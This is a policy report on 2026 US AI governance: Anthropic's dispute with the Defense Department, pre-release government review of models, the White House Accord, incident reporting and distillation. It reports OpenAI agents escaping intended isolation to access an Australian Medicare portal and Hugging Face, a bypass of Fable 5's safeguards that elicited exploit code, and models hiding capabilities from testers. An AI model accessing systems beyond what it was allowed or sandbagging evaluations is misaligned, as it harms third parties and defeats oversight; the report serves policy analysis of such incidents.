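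The risk that Claude could refuse an order is a strong reason to keep it out of an air-defence system, but a weaker reason to keep it out of a contractor's logistics software, where a refusal causes a delay and someone can switch to another tool. Anthropic had also told the department beforehand not to use Claude for autonomous weapons. Rival models can refuse orders too, so the department has to test them whether or not their developers insist on written limits. On the use of Claude in other contractors' products, Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict the use of suspended or debarred subcontractors. Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the subcontractor problem.

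Anthropic relies heavily on how the government behaved at the time. Officials threatened to declare Claude essential and dangerous in the same meeting. A department may depend on a supplier it distrusts, so these positions are not strictly contradictory. It is much harder to explain why Michael would be close to a deal on 4 March with a company suspected of sabotage, or why the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The six-month removal period is also hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent for 30 days' notice, although removing a widely used tool overnight would have carried its own risks.

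On the text alone, Anthropic's case is weaker under FASCSA than under the older law. Its better argument is that the majority's reading would let an agency head exclude almost any AI supplier after a failed negotiation. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and most have terms of use. If an openly stated limit counts as manipulation, the requirement to find a risk would do little to restrain the agency head.

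### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). They also argue that Hegseth did not give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Law360 reporter Foretek (2026).

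Courts of appeals rarely rehear cases as a full bench. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear this one, and counts three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision.

Michael said on CNBC that day that Anthropic was a risk because its terms did not allow "the things that we need them to do", such as battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is broader than the two limits still in dispute in February, although contractors who buy the commercial version face stricter terms than the military did. His explanation supports the majority's view that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. It also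 supports Henderson, because it describes a supplier that openly declines certain work.

### What contractors must do

The two rulings leave contractors with a narrower ban than the one Hegseth announced. Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, the ban on commercial activity and the President's instruction to other agencies, but the FASCSA designation still applies to Defense Department contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat that designation as an active requirement unless a court or the department changes it.

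According to Mondaq, a contractor does not have to remove Claude or certify anything until a contracting officer tells it to in writing or adds the order to the contract. Federal purchasing rules then require the contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" before promising not to supply or use the excluded products. After that, it must check the government's contracting database for new orders at least every three months and report within three business days of discovering that it has used an excluded product under the contract.

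The ban covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", which is much narrower than section 889. A company that designs a radar for the Navy can be in several positions at once:

| Use of Claude | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| Engineers use it to write the radar's software | Prohibited |
| A subcontractor uses it to test the radar's software | Prohibited |
| The personnel department uses it to draft job advertisements | Normally allowed |
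| The same engineers use it on a civilian product | Normally allowed |
| The radar contains code that Claude wrote before the order | Unclear |

Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because they had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce. Code doesn't show which model wrote it, and a bill of materials doesn't normally list the model either. A cautious company may therefore ban Claude everywhere rather than risk signing a false certificate, which would give the order much of the effect that Hegseth had no authority to impose.

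Before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It has since done well, and in the November interview CNBC put its stock market value at almost $2 trillion after its first day of trading. But the injunction had blocked the widest measures by then, so the company's success is little evidence of what effect those measures would have had. A small company that depends on defence contracts could not have waited six months for a judgment.

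### Will companies still disclose limits and risks?

Other developers now have a reason to say less about their concerns. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *CCIA's D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

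A developer's safety warnings can also be used as evidence against it. In November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier models, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). Developers publish similar warnings in the model cards that agencies request and in the risk reports that California requires.

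How a company reacts will depend on what it has to disclose. It has to disclose a restriction in its terms of use, because customers can't follow a restriction they don't know about, but it can drop the restriction to avoid a fight. It could also train a model to refuse certain tasks without telling anyone, which the government's lawyers said they feared from Anthropic. Excluding a company for a disclosed restriction makes a hidden one look safer to companies, though only until someone finds it. A secret change to a military model would be a strong case for exclusion under either statute, even on Lin's reading.

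Disclosure rules keep companies from going completely silent. For example, GSA's contract clause requires contractors to report weakened safeguards, and California can fine a large developer that publishes no risk framework. But a company can satisfy most of these rules with careful, general language. It is more likely to cut what it now volunteers, such as a frank description of a test its model failed.

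So far the evidence for this is mostly prediction. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the designation would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, and nobody has yet measured a change in what developers publish. Congress could reduce the risk by barring agencies from excluding a supplier solely because of a limit it had disclosed. Agencies would still be free to buy from someone else. Neither statute has such a rule.

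## Government review of models before release

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to let the government examine some models before anyone outside the company could use them. Executive Order 14409 makes this review voluntary and gives no agency the power to stop a release. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to switch them off.

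### Claude Mythos and the drafts of the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Finding such flaws helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

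Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 more organisations. The White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all. Anthropic later enlarged the programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. At that stage Anthropic chose its partners, and the government had no formal role in the choice.

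Officials considered stronger measures that spring. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. An early draft of the executive order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, and a later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned the 90-day draft in May, and on 2 June he signed a version that made review voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

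### The procedure

The order, as published by the White House, leaves the details to a later framework but sets out the main steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies test the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets them compare models.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether the model passes the threshold. He must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
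4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
6. The developer releases the model more widely. The order sets no date or condition for this step.

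The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave agencies access for two days would still have followed the order.

The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use that section to require a licence, but a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue on the basis of the order.

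The order does not let the NSA demand an unreleased model, so a developer that does not take part can avoid the NSA's benchmarking until launch. Once the model is on public sale, the NSA can test it as any other customer could. Breaking Defense (2026) interprets the order as leaving no way to opt out of the benchmarking, which is true only of models on public sale.

### What government testers get to see

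The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was testing unreleased models well before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with its predecessor in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, and the two older agreements were renegotiated to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Avcıoğlu (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

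Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it can do without them. In the finished product, a refusal would show only that the safeguards had worked. Someone who stole the weights could remove many of those safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The agreements also cover tests after release.

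CAISI has no permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed any of the bills that would establish it by statute. Both CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute depend on developers' consent. The British institute, a government body, tests frontier models before and after release but cannot block them.

The American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. In the American part, o1 solved 18 of 40 cybersecurity challenges (45 per cent), while the best of the older models solved 14 (35 per cent). The sample was small, but readers could see its size and what the testers had measured.

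CAISI may no longer be allowed to publish such reports. Mahasenan (2026) reported in June, in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, that the White House had told CAISI to stop releasing evaluations of advanced models and to share the results only within government. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both reports come from small outlets, so the claim needs some caution, but it is consistent with the secrecy of the new benchmark.

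### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for general use. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that appear to seek or give help with a cyberattack.

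At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

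| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls; Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI gives a small group access to GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after about 18 days |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

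The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because less capable models identified the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a stake in these comparisons, although the method was simple enough for others to repeat.

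Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI, the government's tester, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, CAISI rated the original safeguards more highly than the directive implied. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

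The directive's legal basis is uncertain. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable 5's users receive answers, not the model's weights, and BIS had long held that the results of remote computing were not controlled exports. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation and warns that developers may need ways to check users' nationality. Anthropic complied the same day and negotiated.

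Many security specialists opposed the directive. Tech Policy Press describes an open letter, organised by the security expert Alex Stamos, that urged the administration to reverse it. The government could reply that it had to act before it knew how far the bypass reached. A short suspension is easy to undo, unlike an attack on a hospital or power grid. This argument would justify a pause of a few days better than one of more than two weeks, especially once Anthropic could show that other models on sale did the same things.

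### A framework that outsiders cannot read

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, according to its statement in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch less than two weeks later. Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

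The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to turn such arrangements into a framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, but Axios could not learn what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials discussed it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

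The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). There is no public list of the companies that have joined or the models the NSA has designated. At least four models went through some form of government review in mid-2026: Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and 3.5 Flash Cyber. These reviews took place before the framework was complete, so they show how the administration behaved that summer but not how the framework works.

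Companies that attended the August meeting know more about the review framework than their competitors. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers may need the most warning, since they can't withdraw a published model. Axios (2026) adds in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that nobody outside the process knows whether foreign governments can become trusted partners.

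### How voluntary is it?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system licensing in all but name. His main evidence is that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. OpenAI could reasonably have expected similar treatment if it refused. The Defense Department had also excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. A company that wants government business has reason to accept a request even when no law requires it to.

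However, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test their models since 2024, when no such threat existed. Testing gives the companies expert advice and some protection if a model later causes harm. In June, Anthropic promised to expand early access, assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for the testers' research. But it published those promises on the day the government lifted the controls, so they are poor evidence that developers would freely choose the same terms.

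Anthropic worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the directive still came three days after release. A developer could conclude that testing is not worth the trouble, or that it needs explicit approval before launching, which is roughly what happened with GPT-5.6. In practice, such approval is close to a licence, but without published criteria or an obvious way to appeal.

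Several critics want Congress to create a formal power to block models. Anthropic says the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. An article in War on the Rocks argues for a formal review body because sudden suspensions push customers towards Chinese models. Such a law would give the government more formal power, but developers would know the rules and could challenge a decision.

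An agency could make the framework binding on some companies without action by Congress by writing participation into its contracts. The General Services Administration already takes a similar approach with a new contract clause that lets the government test a contractor's language model.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Early access to a covered model lets a partner find flaws in its own systems before attackers get similar tools. If officials help choose the partners, they can reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee.

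Nobody has shown that this has happened. The order says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and favouring a political party would be hard to reconcile with that purpose. The order also gives the developer a part in choosing who gets early access. Leaving the choice to companies carries risks too, since a developer could favour its investors or largest customers.

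The administration's handling of CAISI makes the worry more credible. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Officials may have been genuinely concerned about a conflict of interest, but Burns had already given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

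The government can reasonably argue against naming partners, because a list would show attackers which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool. That argument doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners. If the government published those criteria, a hospital or software company that officials had turned down could at least ask which one it had failed to meet.

### A threshold nobody outside can check

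The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public cannot learn what criteria the government uses or how it reaches its conclusions. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold. A foreign company's own government may also not want it to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark tasks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them without losing the underlying skill. Some tasks might also reveal which flaws the NSA knows about or how it attacks foreign networks. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its result even if it is never made public.

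The White House has kept much more secret than these reasons justify. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework's rules on confidentiality, deadlines or the protection of developers' trade secrets. Officials could also publish how many models they have tested and how many passed the threshold without revealing any of the benchmark's tasks.

Outside scrutiny matters because test scores are uncertain. Suppose a benchmark has 40 equally hard tasks, a model has a 45 per cent chance of solving each, and the threshold is 50 per cent. The expected score is 18, but chance makes it vary from one run to the next, with a standard deviation of

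√(40 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.1 tasks

The model therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of solving 20 or more tasks and so counting as covered. With 400 such tasks, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. The real benchmark may be large enough to avoid this problem, but only people with a security clearance can check whether it is.

### Capability compared with compute

Unlike the compute thresholds used for reporting duties, the NSA's threshold measures what a model can do.

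| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the result | Usually before training | After testing a working model |
| Who can check it | Anyone who knows the cluster and the length of the run | Anyone with access to the model and the tests |
| Small model with dangerous skills | Missed | Covered, if someone tests it |
| Large model without them | Covered | Not covered |
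| Main source of error | Better training methods | Weak testing, or a model that hides what it can do |

A capability threshold is better suited to release decisions because it concerns the danger that officials want to prevent. It can also cover a small model distilled from a larger one. But a model's test score depends on how well the testers use it. A model that fails a hacking task on its own may succeed when testers give it better software tools and more time.

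It can also be unclear whether safeguards count as part of the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying capability, so a test with the safeguards removed should put both on the same side of the threshold. Yet Anthropic considered only one of them safe for the public. Restricting every covered model would ignore that difference, but if a government exempts models with strong safeguards, it must also judge how easily users can get around them.

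Compute and capability thresholds can work together. Compute serves as the first filter, a role Heim and Koessler defend, and a capability test can then determine what happens next. Executive Order 14409 has no compute filter, so the NSA may not learn of a dangerous model before the public does unless the developer volunteers.

### Are 30 days enough?

The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify risks. Running a benchmark may take only days, but testers need longer to learn how to get the best results from an unfamiliar model, and the search for ways around its safeguards can continue indefinitely. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the Amazon researchers still found a way around them. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to such workarounds.

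A longer review would find more problems, but it would also delay defenders. Agencies get a covered model before the trusted partners do, so each extra day of review is a day that software companies cannot use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Competition also adds pressure to keep reviews short. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 30 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, so a 90-day review would have lasted three times as long as that gap.

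How much time agencies need also depends on what they can do with the results. The order does not specify what happens if agencies find a serious danger on the 29th day. They can ask the developer to wait, but if it refuses, they have to use another legal power, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on companies to check themselves. Trump published the text on Truth Social and called the accord "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

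The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
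- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees repairs.

The accord covers more dangers than the executive order, and it applies during training as well as before release. But the auditors report to the company's board, not to an agency. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. An auditor that is too strict also risks losing its client. The proposed FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license the organisations that assess the largest developers.

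On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
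| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This could help if the auditors advise on the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when checking compliance with it. The companies and the White House have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Semafor's coverage.

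The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October as the "Super Intelligence Force", must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

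## Incident reports and shared threat intelligence

Reviewers cannot predict everything a model will do after release, so governments also need to learn quickly when a model causes harm or breaks into someone's computers. Developers report such incidents to regulators, companies warn one another about attackers, and companies and intelligence agencies exchange information about foreign threats.

| | Developer to regulator | Company to company | Company and intelligence agency |
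|---|---|---|---|
| What they send | An account of an incident | Technical signs of an attack, such as the network addresses behind it | Warnings about foreign attackers in one direction, company records in the other |
| How fast | By a legal deadline | As fast as they choose | Often only after officials have removed secret details |
| Protection | Confidentiality rules, such as exemption from public-records laws | Private agreements, and a 2015 law on cyber threats | Classification, and the same 2015 law |
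| What the recipient can do | Ask questions, warn others and, in the EU, restrict the model | Search its own records and block accounts | Gather more intelligence, or alert police and export officials |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the government.

### Definitions and deadlines

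California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The 24-hour report goes to law enforcement, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets a deadline in days for developers that sign it.

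| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Largely the same as in California |
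| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

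California defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model normally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is the same as the FRONTIER Act's, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and copied its records without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

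### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, was researching medical spending for an internal test when it opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records.

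OpenAI discovered the intrusion, which the Australian government had not noticed, by searching its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had documented it by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

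Of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, 54 passed before the date by which OpenAI had documented it, and 29 passed afterwards. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period, because the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. Counting from 12 August gives these dates:

| Deadline | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August |
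| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| California, 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual email | 10 September |

Any of the three deadlines would have required a report at least two weeks sooner, but none clearly applied. The intrusion probably fell outside California's definition because nobody was hurt. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU's rules cover models on the European market, and OpenAI was running this agent internally without the usual public safeguards.

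The reports would also have gone to the wrong government. The California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the computer that a model broke into. A rule requiring developers to notify that owner and a designated national contact would have helped Australia more than any of these deadlines, and could have saved much of the nine days that Canberra lost after the email arrived.

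OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as now believing it is "better to inform even with partial information". A company searching billions of old runs has some reason to wait, since early notices will include false alarms. A short notice within 72 hours, followed by a full account some weeks later, would address most of that concern.

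The other 54 days depended on whether OpenAI was looking for such incidents. The company now spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar ones, and has notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Nobody could have traced the agent without those records, so a duty to keep and search them may matter as much as a deadline. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

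### Hugging Face

OpenAI began that review because of a larger incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet.

Hugging Face itself detected the attack and recorded more than 17,000 events. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the company's own credentials. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

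A legal deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to the attack. It might have found the link sooner if it had received Hugging Face's technical evidence. The agents were still moving through OpenAI's own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI might have stopped them on 17 July if Hugging Face had been able to send the network addresses and times of the attack to every large developer, and each had been required to check them against its logs within a day.

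Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the full extent of the problem. The intrusion into the Medicare portal happened between those two dates, and nobody had noticed it yet. California's law would probably not have required a report of the May activity, since it had injured no one. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses to catch such warning signs, and an AI rule with the same purpose would have to cover unauthorised access by an agent even when it does no damage.

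Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May or the discovery on 19 July.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it tried to analyse its logs with frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained attack code. Its staff switched to an open-weight model running on their own machines. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions. Victims would lose less time if developers approved security teams for such access before an attack.

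### The clearinghouse and other sharing bodies

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with help from cybersecurity and intelligence officials. AI models can find flaws much faster than people can fix them, and several teams often report the same flaw. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse should coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and prioritize repairs. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

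The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It said the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has since launched software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then go to VINCE, an older platform where researchers and software makers coordinate a fix before publishing the flaw. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, which accepts anonymous reports.

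Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at launch, the administration had not said who would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

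Gold Eagle handles software flaws, so it doesn't fit either incident well. Australia and Hugging Face needed to know who had broken in and what they had taken. If OpenAI had sent its Medicare finding to a clearinghouse like it, the flaw might have been repaired without anyone investigating the intrusion.

The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center would come closer. Banks, hospitals and other industries have such centres, where members warn each other about attacks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for threats to AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, but set no opening date. The White House announcement of Gold Eagle a year later does not mention the centre.

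AI developers already have a private channel for sharing information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to those models and potentially dangerous capabilities. Only members take part, so Hugging Face could not have relied on the Forum to get its evidence to OpenAI. Because members share in confidence, outsiders cannot easily judge how useful the agreement has been.

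In June 2026, a few days after the executive order, President Trump sent intelligence agencies a memorandum on AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that he told them to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries. The memorandum binds only the agencies, so developers can still decide what to tell them. Much of this work is secret, so the public has little evidence of what the memorandum has achieved.

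### Tracing distillation

Companies and the government have cooperated most visibly in the dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing the same to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

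| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies | Details attached to requests led to specific researchers |
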